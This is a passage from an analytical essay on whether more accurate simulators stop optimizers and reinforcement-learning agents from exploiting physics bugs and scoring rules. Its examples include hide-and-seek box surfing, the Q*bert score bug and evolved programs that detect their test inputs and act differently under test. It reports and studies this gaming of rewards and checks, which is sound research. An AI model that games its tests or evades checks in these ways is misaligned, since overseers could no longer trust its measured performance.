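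Nine goals against seven, in ten attempts each, is very weak evidence. If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear more than half the time. Adding the test with a defender strengthens the case. The combined score is 18 of 20 against 11 of 20, and equally good policies would differ by at least that much only about 3 percent of the time, so the detailed simulator probably did train the better policy. One technique that policy learned was to bump the ball toward the goal with small sideways movements, which worked better than kicking.

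Labiosa and colleagues ran all of the simulated tests in SimRobot, which one would expect to favor the policy trained there. Yet with only a goalkeeper as opponent, the SimRobot policy scored lower than the AbstractSim policy, 62 to 77, a margin unlikely to be luck. A team that chose its policy by simulated score would have picked the one that did worse on real robots. The SimRobot policy also scored more often on real robots than in the simulator that trained it, so its G was negative. The experiment therefore supports training in a detailed simulator, but not because the detail removed an exploit. Labiosa and colleagues don't identify any artifact that the AbstractSim policy depended on.

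Studies of robotic fish come closer to testing whether better simulation removes exploits. The ETH team's fluid model had no wake and rewarded a fast flutter, so the team restricted the policy to slower strokes. Lin, Liu and Wang (2024), in *Learning Agile Swimming*, instead simulated the three-dimensional flow around the body. Other researchers had trained fish to swim without a preset rhythm, but the results were clumsy, and Lin and colleagues blamed this largely on the lack of a simulator that was both fast and accurate. Their simulator, FishGym, uses the lattice Boltzmann method, which models a fluid as particles moving and colliding on a grid. An ordinary PC needs two seconds to compute one second of swimming, and training took a million steps and 11 hours.

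The policy set the angles of three joints directly, 50 times a second, without being constrained to a slow rhythm. The real robotic fish, about half a meter long, reached a target 1.5 meters behind it in five seconds, and its movements closely matched the simulated ones. In three runs per controller on a star-shaped course with 21 waypoints, the policy was clearly faster than three existing controllers and used about as much energy.

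Lin and colleagues adjusted the simulator before training and did not adjust the policy afterward. They matched the density of each body segment to the real fish, fitted the response of the motors, and added the wireless link's delay of about 0.07 seconds, with random variation. About 30 seconds of real data were enough for this. They then tested the effect of leaving out each transfer technique, with five trials per omission. Every omission lowered the real-world score. Leaving out the motor calibration lowered it most, so a full simulation of the water evidently could not make up for badly modeled motors.

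Even with every adjustment, the real robotic fish scored lower than the simulated one. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the shape of the rubber skin and in the surface materials. *Egocentric Station Holding of Robotic Fish in Unknown Turbulent Background Flow* (2026) later applied the same general approach to harder conditions. Its policy was trained in a similar solver, also calibrated with real data, and then held a real fish in place in a flow tank without measuring the flow directly.

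The two fish projects fit the first position. A policy free to choose its stroke fluttered in a simulator with no wake, and a similarly free policy learned to swim well in one that computed the flow. But the fish differ in size, build and number of motors, and Lin and colleagues penalized fast joint movements, which discourages fluttering in any simulator. Neither group trained the same fish with the same reward in both kinds of simulator.

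### Hinges and drawers

A simulator has to model the objects around a robot accurately, as well as the robot's own body. Public libraries contain thousands of 3D models of cabinets, laptops and other objects with moving parts, but most lack values for mass, friction and damping. Simulators fill the gaps with default values, which make the hinges stick or swing about. Pham (2026), in *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects*, used a vision-language model, which works with both images and text, to estimate the missing values. If a physics simulator then found that the parts overlapped in their starting position, the vision-language model corrected the position.

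Pham trained a simulated robot arm by reinforcement learning on nine tasks, such as closing a suitcase or pressing a stapler. The tasks, rewards and amount of training were the same for each version of the objects. The arm succeeded 97.5 percent of the time with Pham's corrected objects and 11.1 percent with objects prepared by hand for an earlier project. It succeeded 45.7 percent of the time with objects from a method that combined 25 separate estimates from the vision-language model.

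Most of the faults here were the opposite of exploits, because they kept the arm from succeeding. Pham reports one exception, a cabinet whose drawer resisted, oscillated or sprang back in the three uncorrected versions. The policies still closed it every time by pushing repeatedly, and Pham describes this as exploiting the simulator's artifacts. It is a doubtful case if an exploit's score should disappear with the artifact, since the arm also closed the corrected drawer every time. It does show that a perfect success rate can hide bad physics, which Pham found by looking at how the drawers moved.

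A high success rate in simulation also doesn't show that the corrected objects are accurate, because a hinge that is too loose would be easy to close. To test their accuracy, Pham ran existing policies, which other groups had fine-tuned on data from real robots, on 11 tasks with both simulated and real objects. The policy that did best in simulation succeeded 45 percent of the time with the corrected objects and 67 percent with the real ones, and its simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.68 across tasks. With the hand-prepared objects, it succeeded 9 percent of the time and the correlation was 0.32. The correction brought the simulation much closer to reality, but the simulated tasks were still harder than the real ones. Optimization doesn't favor errors that lower the score, so fixing them makes training more productive but doesn't remove an exploit.

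### What a successful transfer proves

If a policy works on a real robot, the simulator's errors did little harm on that task and with that amount of search. The simulator may still have errors that a larger search would exploit. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 triggers a bug big enough to make it win. A search of 1,000 random candidates will miss the bug 99 percent of the time, and its winner may transfer well. A search of a million candidates in the same simulator will find about ten that trigger the bug, and one of them will win. Reinforcement learning doesn't draw candidates at random, but it too can reach stranger behavior if it runs longer or under fewer restrictions.

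Policies also transfer from simulators that are plainly wrong. The ETH fish swam to many of its targets even though its simulated motor corrected position errors about 150 times as strongly as the real one, as Maloney and colleagues later found. Some navigation policies have transferred well after training with no physics of motion. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate.

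Those who think better simulation removes exploits can accept all this. They can argue that a simulator's remaining errors only need to be small enough that policies exploiting them don't outscore the others. The Spot procedure suggests how to get there: train a policy, record it on the robot, refit the simulator and train again. If each round uncovers a smaller error than the last, the exploits will eventually stop mattering.

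The case is weakest on whether the errors do shrink in this way. Miller's group stopped after one round because the robot already ran well. Kadian's group chose settings for testing existing policies, and Lin's group trained in a single calibrated simulator. None of them then ran a much larger search in the corrected simulator to see what else it would find. Miller's group does name an error that such a search might exploit. Their simulator does not limit the power Spot can distribute among its motors, and even after the fitting, the real legs swung more slowly than the simulated ones. A search for still higher speeds would probably favor leg movements that need more power than the real robot can deliver.

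## The case that exploits only move

People who think exploits only move would expect a new policy to exploit the missing power limit if Miller's group trained Spot to run even faster. If the group then added the limit, they would expect the next policy to exploit something else. They argue that every physics engine contains errors, some of which raise the scores of some candidates. An optimizer keeps the highest-scoring candidates, so it will find those errors, as Sims warned. Fixing one error leaves the others in place, so exploits persist however many errors engineers fix.

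The premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that some error will always remain that could raise some candidate's score. The next search will return a candidate that exploits this error only if the search comes across it and the error adds enough to the candidate's score to beat the best ordinary candidate. The argument also doesn't show that the next exploit will raise scores as much as the last one or be as easy to find.

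The earlier example of 1,000 candidates shows how much this matters. Suppose again that real scores and ordinary errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and that the engine has three bugs. Bug A adds 10 points to one candidate in 100, bug B adds 10 points to one in 10,000, and bug C adds 1 point to one in 100. At first, a candidate with A wins almost every time. Once engineers fix A, the search finds a candidate with B in only about one run in ten. It nearly always finds candidates with C, but the best of them scores about 3.2 on average, compared with about 4.6 for the best ordinary candidate, so C wins in fewer than one run in ten. Fixing A alone therefore ends the problem in more than four runs out of five.

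The problem returns if the team searches 100,000 candidates, since some of them will almost certainly trigger bug B. So whether exploits persist in practice depends on whether engineers remove bugs faster than searches grow, and on how many new bugs the repairs introduce.

### Hide-and-seek

The most famous exploits in this literature come from a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of one to three simulated agents against each other in MuJoCo. The arena had walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers were frozen for the first 96 of 240 steps. At each later step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if they weren't, and the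 seekers got the opposite.

Each team's new strategy gave the other team a reason to change its own. The last count in the table comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the rest come from Baker and colleagues.

| Games played, in millions | New behavior |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 | Hiders lock boxes together into forts |
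| About 100 | Seekers push ramps up to the forts and jump in |
| About 110 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| About 458 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Only the ride on the box, which the group called box surfing, depends on an artifact. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, even when it wasn't touching the floor, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could push itself along and take the box with it. A person on a real box has nothing to push against. Requiring contact with the floor probably would have prevented box surfing, but shorter time steps or a better contact solver would not have, because the mistake was in the rule for movement.

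Baker and colleagues don't report making that change. The physics stayed the same, and the hiders made box surfing much harder by locking the boxes. Their reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. The group had expected ramp defense to be the last stage, but box surfing emerged after about 270 million more games. A team that stopped training at 200 million games would have had no reason to suspect that the movement rule was wrong.

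The agents found other loopholes too. Some hiders left the arena, shielding themselves with boxes. In the published version, agents lose 10 points if they go too far outside an 18-meter square. A real child could also run off with a box, so the fault was in the objective, which the penalty corrected. According to Inverse, agents also got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles, which real walls would prevent. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues penalized both teams for taking objects outside. That penalty discourages pushing ramps through the walls but doesn't fix the simulated walls. Packt Hub, repeating a list from OpenAI, adds that seekers could use ramps to launch themselves upward.

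Baker and colleagues published no log of which change followed which exploit, so readers can't tell whether one repair led to the next exploit, although this looks like a cycle of repairs and new exploits. They describe the agents' skill at exploiting small inaccuracies as a problem for future research, and OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

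They did measure the effect of changing a penalty in a related game, in which three hiders had to protect food from two seekers. The group expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers were frozen, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This strategy took 35 billion samples of play to emerge with no penalty, about 70 billion when hiders lost a point for going near the arena's walls after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when the penalty applied all the time. Under the constant penalty, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers away, but the seekers still ended up in the corner. Maloney's group similarly expected that filtering the robotic fish's motor commands would only make it flutter faster.

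The penalty was meant to keep the hiders near the food, though, not to protect the seekers, and trapping the seekers broke no physical law. The experiment shows that restricting one route to a high score can leave another open, but it doesn't test a fix aimed at the strategy itself.

### What the next search found

Better evidence would come from cases in which someone fixed a particular fault and ran the search again. Lehman and colleagues collected several such stories.

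| Project | What the researchers fixed | What the next search produced |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's jumpers | Collision faults that threw creatures into the air | Many ways of moving that broke no physical law |
| NERO, a video game with evolving robots | An engine bug that let robots wiggle up vertical walls | Robots that walked around the walls |
| Punch's carbon atoms | An energy model that let atoms occupy the same point | Arrangements that broke another physical law |
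| Krcah's jumpers | A score that rewarded tall bodies for standing still | Tall bodies that somersaulted |
| Ofria's self-copying programs | A test that the programs could recognize | Programs that passed the test by chance |

Peter Krcah first scored simulated creatures by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most grew to about 15 centimeters and jumped about 7, but some were just tall towers. He then scored creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Evolution produced a heavy "head" on a long thin pole, which kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. This exploit was more obvious than the first, and some of these creatures scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumpers, though scores under two different rules are hard to compare.

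Charles Ofria was studying computer programs that copy themselves and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop copying when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. After that, the programs performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. This exploit was weaker because the test caught many of the programs that used it. Ofria ended it by tracking how fast each lineage copied itself in the normal environment and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

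More accurate physics would not have helped Krcah or Ofria, because Krcah's fault was in the score and Ofria's was in the test. The other three stories involve faulty physics. After the repairs, the search produced legitimate behavior in two of them and broke another physical law in Punch's. Three cases can't establish a rate, especially since Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. A repair that simply worked is less surprising, so the collection probably exaggerates how often exploits come back.

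### Bugs in commercial games

Bugs that raise a player's score can go undiscovered in a commercial game even after millions of people have played it for years. The Atari game Q\*bert is an example. The player hops around a pyramid of platforms, and finishing one level should lead to the next. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained policies for Q\*bert and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy. Their program made 798 random variations of a policy at a time, played a game with each, and averaged the best 50 to get the next policy.

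In Q\*bert, one policy completed the first level and then jumped about, apparently at random. The game didn't advance, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. They add that even developers of another version of the game had not known of the bug. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, thought the behavior looked wrong but doubted that the arcade version would do the same, according to Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive*. If Davis is right, the port to a home console introduced the bug.

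The bug could earn many points but was hard to find and hard to use. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three ten-hour training runs on Q\*bert, each on 400 processors. The best run's final policy averaged 263,242 points over 30 games, but 22 of those games ended with low scores. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The group reports finding bugs in only one of its eight games.

It also found a second trick in Q\*bert, in which the policy repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid after it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that killing the enemy earned enough points to replace the lost life, which would make this an exploit of the scoring rules. Lehman and colleagues instead describe a known bug that keeps the game from counting the death. Either way, someone who had fixed only this trick would have left a much higher-scoring one in the game.

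Game studios now use learning agents to look for such problems before release, partly because testing by hand is slow. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) reports that *Battlefield V* required tests of 601 features, which would have taken people about half a million hours. An agent is also not told how the designers meant people to play. For *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues built a small test level at the game company Electronic Arts in which one wall looked solid but had no collision surface. A scripted agent that followed a map of the intended routes never tried the wall, but the learning agent walked through it. Learning agents also found all five places in another level where a player would get stuck. The researchers had planted these faults, and they did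 not fix them and then retrain the agents.

A later project at the same company comes closest to measuring what a search finds once the best exploit is gone. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, 2026) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. There is no real rink to compare the game with, so an exploit here means a way of scoring that the designers didn't want. The agents had roughly a human player's controls and reaction time.

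In twenty separate training runs, nine agents learned to score with a snapshot from the left and eleven with a backhand shot from the right. Fuchs and colleagues note that developers using ordinary reinforcement learning would have to fix the goalie's response to these shots before they were likely to see anything else. Their method can find other exploits without that fix because, after each agent finishes training, the next one gets no reward for scoring with the same type of shot from within two meters of the same place. Two experiments of ten rounds each found the original two strategies and eight more. Some agents scored without shooting, which surprised the researchers and at first caused a bug in their setup.

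When the group first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. These exploits remained because the experiment used an outdated version of the game. This is good evidence that a single search can find the best exploit and miss many others. If the developers had fixed the snapshot and the backhand and trained again, they would probably have seen new exploits straight away.

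This is weaker evidence that the later exploits are as easy to find as the earlier ones. Ten rounds took 14 hours and thirty took 48, an average of 84 minutes per round in the shorter experiment and 96 in the longer one. But a round also ends when an agent stops improving, so an unsuccessful round can be as quick as a successful one. Withholding reward may also have different effects from repairing the goalie. A real repair might weaken several exploits at once, or it might move the goalie to one side and leave the other side open. None of these projects reports a count of exploits before and after a set of repairs.

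### Errors in physics engines

Researchers have also tested physics engines directly, without waiting for an optimizer to find a bug. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) describes a program that generates thousands of starting states, simulates each one and checks the result against basic physics. The check relies on the fact that in a system without friction or chaos, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state if the outside forces are fixed. If an engine predicts that they do, it has made an error.

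The program also checks the engine's gradients. A gradient measures how a small change at the start would alter the result, and some training methods use gradients to improve a policy faster. The program starts from two slightly different states and follows the engine's gradients to bring their outcomes together. If the outcomes stay apart, it reports the gradients as wrong.

Xiao and colleagues tested four engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Stanford's Nimble, and Taichi. They ran two scenes in each, such as a robot arm or balls bouncing between walls, with 10,000 starting states per scene. Of the 80,000 tests, 5,932 (7.4 percent) produced errors, though the group concedes that 341 of these may be false alarms. The error rate ranged from 4.3 percent in Warp to 11.8 percent in Brax, both with bouncing balls.

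These figures count starting states, and one bug can affect thousands of them. With help from the engines' developers, the group had traced seven bugs by the time of publication, and the developers had fixed two. Taichi's compiler produced wrong code for some gradients, and Warp sometimes lost gradients when it reused stored programs on the graphics processor. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, although objects can touch earlier in the step. A user had independently found the Brax fault after getting poor training results, and the developers called it one of the big problems in most simulators.

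More than half of the errors involved a gradient that pointed in the wrong direction. Such an error can ruin training, but it doesn't give any candidate an undeserved score, because the score comes from the simulated motion. The Nimble bug is more worrying because when several objects collided at once, the engine applied each impulse twice, which doubled the total momentum. A simulated creature that could arrange such collisions would gain speed that real physics wouldn't allow.

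Random starting states seldom trigger that bug, because they rarely make several objects collide at once. Xiao and colleagues therefore had their program favor starting states far from those that had already passed, which typically uncovered 30 to 40 percent more errors and in one scene almost tripled the number. But the tests excluded friction, so they could not detect errors in how feet grip the ground, which matter a great deal for walking robots.

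None of this shows whether exploits become rarer as an engine matures. Xiao and colleagues tested only one version of each engine. They had to use an older version of Nimble because a bug introduced in a newer one kept crashing their tests, so an engine can evidently get worse in one respect between releases. The false contacts that Zhou's group found in PhysX in 2026 show that a widely used engine can still have a serious error after many years of development, but we can't tell from one late discovery whether there used to be more such errors.

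Nobody appears to have published a count of exploits across successive releases of one engine, though it would not be especially hard to do. Researchers could run the same optimizer on the same tasks in each old release, with the same computing budget, and count how many of the winning solutions depend on an artifact. Checking them by eye would be slow, but *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) compares automatic ways of spotting physics bugs from a program's behavior, including anomaly detectors and AI models that analyze several kinds of data. Until someone does this, the claims that exploits never run out and that they steadily disappear are both guesses.

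### Searching without a simulator

Testing candidates in reality avoids every simulator error, and a few researchers have done this with electronic circuits. In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved circuits directly on a chip whose internal connections software can change. He wanted a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, he had one that did so perfectly.

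According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit worked only at the temperatures in Thompson's lab and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. Those parts apparently affected it through a subtle electromagnetic coupling that a human designer would be unlikely to think of using.

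In an experiment they described in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. One of their circuits instead worked as a radio and scored well by picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

Neither case used a simulator, so there was no artifact, and the physics was perfect. But if S is the score on the test bench and R is the score on another chip or in another room, the gap G could still be large. This is the bias Muratore and colleagues described, except with one real setting instead of many simulated ones.

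These experiments are the best support for the idea that some kind of exploit survives any improvement in accuracy. They don't show that a simulator will always have more errors to exploit, and the remedy for these exploits is to vary the test conditions rather than improve a simulator. Thompson could have scored each circuit on several chips at several temperatures, and Bird and Layzell could have moved their equipment between rooms. Depending on the test conditions isn't always a defect, since Thompson's circuit did what he asked and would suit someone who needed it to work only on that chip at that temperature.

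## The case for simulating less

Varying the test conditions can also stop a search from exploiting a simulator. A candidate can depend on an exact friction value or sensor reading only if that value is the same on every trial, so the simulator's builder can prevent this by changing the value between trials. People who hold the third position think this is a better use of effort than modeling every doubtful detail more accurately. They would leave out any detail the task doesn't need.

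### Adding noise

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, partly because real sensors are unreliable. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether a simulator built from careful measurements, with the right amount of noise, could avoid this failure.

The researchers used the Khepera robot, which has two wheels, eight infrared sensors and a body 5.8 centimeters across. They measured how its sensors and motors responded, fitted equations to the measurements, and recorded how much the readings varied. Then they evolved neural networks in simulation to avoid obstacles or find a lamp. Some runs had no noise, some had the measured amount, and some had noise with twice the measured standard deviation. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level.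 They scored by eye, out of 10, how good each behavior was in simulation and how closely the real robot reproduced it.

| Task | Noise in the simulator | Quality in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Finding the lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
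| Finding the lamp | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Finding the lamp | Doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 |

One noise-free run produced a controller that exploited the simulator by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which took the simulated robot around the arena forever and earned a good score. The real Khepera never turned by quite the same angle twice, so it couldn't settle into the loop, and it hit things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

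Too much noise also led to an exploit. One controller used a light sensor on each side to find the lamp, but when the robot faced the lamp directly, neither sensor got quite enough light to make the network respond. In the simulator with doubled noise, random jumps occasionally pushed both readings high enough, and the robot drove forward. The real sensors' readings varied less, and the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. It scored 2 out of 10 for how well it matched the simulation.

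Noise is another simulator parameter that can be set wrong. In both tasks, simulated and real behaviour matched best at the measured noise level, which supports measuring the noise at least as much as adding it. Jakobi and colleagues also suspected that extra noise would blur the simulator's other errors and so make controllers more robust, but they called their evidence for this inconclusive.

### Minimal simulations

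Jakobi later stopped trying to simulate the whole robot. For a complicated machine, a careful simulator could take so long to build and run that evolving controllers on the real robot would be quicker. His *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) describes an alternative he calls a minimal simulation.

The designer first defines the behavior and decides which features of the world it needs. Jakobi calls these features the base set. The simulator models only these features, and only crudely. Anything else that the simulator has to contain varies at random between trials, so a controller that relies on it will do well on some trials and badly on others. The features in the base set vary too, by enough to cover the differences between the model and reality. Each controller goes through several trials, and only controllers that do well in all of them get the highest fitness scores. Jakobi warns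 that with too much variation, no reliable controller will evolve.

Jakobi tried this on an eight-legged robot about 30 centimeters long, with two motors per leg. His simulator left out the ways real legs can collide, slip or pull against one another, which are very hard to model. It represented the robot's movement by two numbers, the speeds of its left and right sides. Each leg's forward or backward motion counted toward the speed of its side, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that was larger when the foot was lower. The simulator also subtracted a small penalty if the robot was unbalanced or its belly touched the ground. It set the sensors as if there were an object on the left, on the right, in front or nowhere, for five simulated seconds each, without modeling the obstacles themselves.

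The physics is wrong, since a leg waving in the air can push the robot along. But the fastest way to move in this simulator is to press down the legs that are moving the right way and lift the others as high as possible, which is also how to walk on a real floor. An optimizer can exploit the error fully and still end up with a good gait. In terms of S = R + G, the error G can be large as long as the candidates with the highest S also have a high R.

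Jakobi argues that he could ignore collisions between legs because they never happen when a robot walks well. That is safe only if the simulator doesn't mistakenly give a high score to a motion it doesn't model. The scoring seems to have prevented this here, even though a programming mistake made early runs apply the penalty for losing balance more or less at random. Controllers from those runs still worked on the real robot.

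Nearly every run produced a reliable controller within about 3,500 generations. A run took around 14 hours and covered more than 11 weeks of simulated time, so the simulator ran at least 130 times faster than real time. Jakobi reports that the real robot walked, turned away from objects and backed off when it bumped into something. He gives no measurements, because the robot had no sensors to record the positions of its legs. The simulator had no random variation and the controllers still transferred, so the experiment supports leaving things out of a simulator but provides no evidence about randomizing them.

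Jakobi concedes that for many robots, nobody can predict which physics a successful behavior will use, or the relevant physics may be as hard to model as the rest. But he already knew what good walking looked like. Building the simulator around an expected solution also makes the search unlikely to find a different one.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization applies the random part of Jakobi's recipe to an ordinary physics engine. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new values for quantities such as masses, friction coefficients and sensor noise. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) credits the technique with producing walking and object-handling policies that worked on real robots without further training.

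The training program looks for the policy with the highest average score over n sampled settings. That score tends to overstate how good the policy is, an error Muratore and colleagues call the simulation optimization bias. Their proof that more settings don't increase the bias uses the fact that an average over n + 1 settings is also the average of n + 1 smaller averages, each leaving out one setting. Choosing a separate policy for each smaller set gives scores at least as high, on average, as choosing one policy for all of them, so scores from smaller samples are at least as optimistic on average.

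A made-up example shows how fast the bias can shrink. A robot gives a box a single push of strength θ, the right strength for that box is ξ, and the robot loses (θ − ξ)² points. Suppose ξ has a standard deviation of 1. The best push for n simulated boxes is the average of their right strengths, and on average

simulated loss = 1 − 1/n

real loss = 1 + 1/n,

if the real box comes from the same distribution. The best possible push would lose 1 point on average, so the bias is 1/n. With one simulated box, the robot gets a perfect score in simulation but loses 2 points in reality. With 100 boxes, the two losses are 0.99 and 1.01.

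Muratore's group used the bias to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm compares a policy with the best one it can find for a sample of settings, and stops when the difference is small enough. Policies trained this way, entirely in simulation, worked on two real balancing machines, one with a ball on a plate and the other with a pendulum on a cart.

Now suppose the simulator uses the wrong law of friction, and real boxes need a push that is 3 units stronger on average. As n grows, the simulated loss still approaches 1, but the real loss approaches 10. The training scores don't reveal the error, because every sampled setting contains it. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the performance gap between a policy trained on a set of simulators and the best policy for the real environment grows more slowly than the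 length of the task. Such a guarantee can hold only if at least one simulator in the set behaves much like reality.

Randomization can therefore remove an exploit that needs a particular value, such as Khepera's exact 90-degree turn. If a bug adds 10 points in only one setting out of ten, its average bonus is one point. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, a bug of that size won fewer than one run in ten. But a bug that adds 10 points in every setting still wins as often as before. Changing the weights of the boxes in hide-and-seek wouldn't have prevented box surfing, since agents could push themselves along in midair whatever the boxes weighed. The ETH group varied its fish's fluid coefficients, but no version of the simulation included a wake. Training in several physics engines would vary some of the equations too, although the engines may share mistakes.

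A common objection is that heavy randomization makes policies overcautious. In the box example, doubling the standard deviation of ξ raises the best possible loss from 1 to 4, because a single push has to suit a wider range of boxes. A walking policy trained on everything from ice to rubber may similarly learn short, slow steps that are safe everywhere, even if the real robot will only walk on concrete. A policy that can sense how the floor responds and adjust its stride avoids some of this overcaution.

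The evidence for the objection is indirect. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) reports better results from ranges that changed during training to favor settings in which the current policy could do well than from fixed ranges. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) reports that the choice of parameters has a large effect on performance in the target environment. The need to choose parameters carefully suggests that wider ranges are not always safer.

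*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) accepts that fixed ranges are often good enough but argues that adjusting them based on a policy's score on the real system improves performance. Offline domain randomization fits the ranges to existing recordings of the real system before training. Both methods rely on real-world measurements, as the first position does, but they use them to find a plausible range instead of one correct value.

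### Navigation without physics

The best-known evidence for simulating less is an experiment with walking robots. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to reach a point up to 30 meters away through unfamiliar, cluttered buildings. Each policy received depth-camera images and, once a second, commanded a forward, sideways and turning speed, but it did not control the legs.

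In the version with physics, a separate controller turned each command into forces at the joints, and the Bullet physics engine calculated the body's motion 240 times a second. The version without physics moved the robot to wherever the commanded speed would have taken it, or left it in place if it would have hit something. Truong and colleagues used both versions in two simulators (Habitat and iGibson) and with three robots (A1, Aliengo and Spot). Each policy trained for three days on eight graphics processors.

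They then ran the Spot policies on a real Spot in a 325-square-meter office lobby not used in training. Boston Dynamics' own software moved the legs. Three separately trained policies of each type attempted the same five trips, for 15 trips per type. Spot's collision avoidance kept it 10 centimeters from obstacles, so the researchers counted how often it came within 20 centimeters.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on real Spot | Commands per trip | Close approaches per trip |
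|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, with physics | 60% | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson, with physics | 20% | about 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat, no physics | 93% | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Habitat, no physics, measured noise | 80% | 100% | 22.7 | 2.8 |

Policies trained in iGibson without physics also succeeded on every real trip. Policies trained with physics commanded lower speeds and often got stuck near obstacles.

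Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to speed and overfitting. A simulator that computes less runs faster, so the policy gets more practice in the same time. In a comparison using the A1 robot in Habitat, the policy trained without physics had about 500 million steps of experience after three days, and the one trained with physics had 50 million after seven. The policy trained without physics succeeded 12 percentage points more often, even when the researchers tested both with physics. A perfectly accurate simulator would have the same disadvantage if it ran as slowly as the one with physics.

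A policy overfits when it comes to depend on peculiarities of its simulator. A policy trained for the A1 robot with Habitat's physics succeeded in 49.8 percent of trips in Habitat but only 22.3 percent with iGibson's physics, although both simulators use the Bullet physics engine. Success rates fell much less when policies trained without physics changed simulators.

The tests on Spot can't separate these causes, because the policies trained without physics had both advantages. Testing a policy trained without physics for only 50 million steps would have helped separate them, but the group didn't test one on the real robot. The results also don't show that removing physics removed an exploit. A policy that exploits a simulator scores high in it, but the policies trained with iGibson's physics succeeded on only 20 percent of simulated trips and did far better on the real robot.

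It's also doubtful that the version with physics was more accurate in the way that mattered. Boston Dynamics doesn't publish Spot's leg controller, so Truong and colleagues trained with a different one that followed commands relatively poorly on Spot. They suspect that policies learned to avoid high speeds because the simulated robot could become unstable at them, although the real one didn't. A simulator in which the robot goes exactly where the policy sends it may have matched the real Spot's behavior more closely.

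Truong's results could also support the case for better simulation. The group measured the difference between commanded and actual speeds in 6,000 trials on the real Spot, then added random errors of that size to the training without physics. Path efficiency, measured by SPL, rose from 82.7 to 88.8 percent. In Kadian's earlier experiments, adding noise that other researchers had measured made the simulator predict real performance less accurately, so the source of the measurements may matter.

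Truong and colleagues limit their claim to robots with a good built-in controller and to tasks that a policy can carry out through high-level commands. They consider accurate simulators essential for learning to handle objects dexterously or control the legs. Later results fit those limits. Labiosa's soccer robots, whose task rewarded small nudges of the ball, did better after training in a detailed simulator. Miller's group had to measure Spot's motors before a policy that controlled the legs directly reached its top speed.

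### Restricting the search

Having a policy command speeds instead of joint forces also restricts the search, which can no longer find strange ways of moving the legs. The ETH fish's frequency limit restricted the search in a similar way. Mauro Birattari's group at the Université libre de Bruxelles recommends this kind of restriction for swarms, groups of robots that carry out a task together.

In 2021 the group compared several popular methods for evolving neural networks to control such robots. A press release from the Université libre de Bruxelles reports that most of the methods gave good results in simulation, but on real robots the differences between them almost disappeared and none performed satisfactorily. Birattari gives the example of robots that must travel back and forth between two areas. In simulation, evolution might produce a robot that drives in a circle passing through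 both. If one of the real robot's wheels is slightly too large or too small, the circle changes size and the robot misses the areas.

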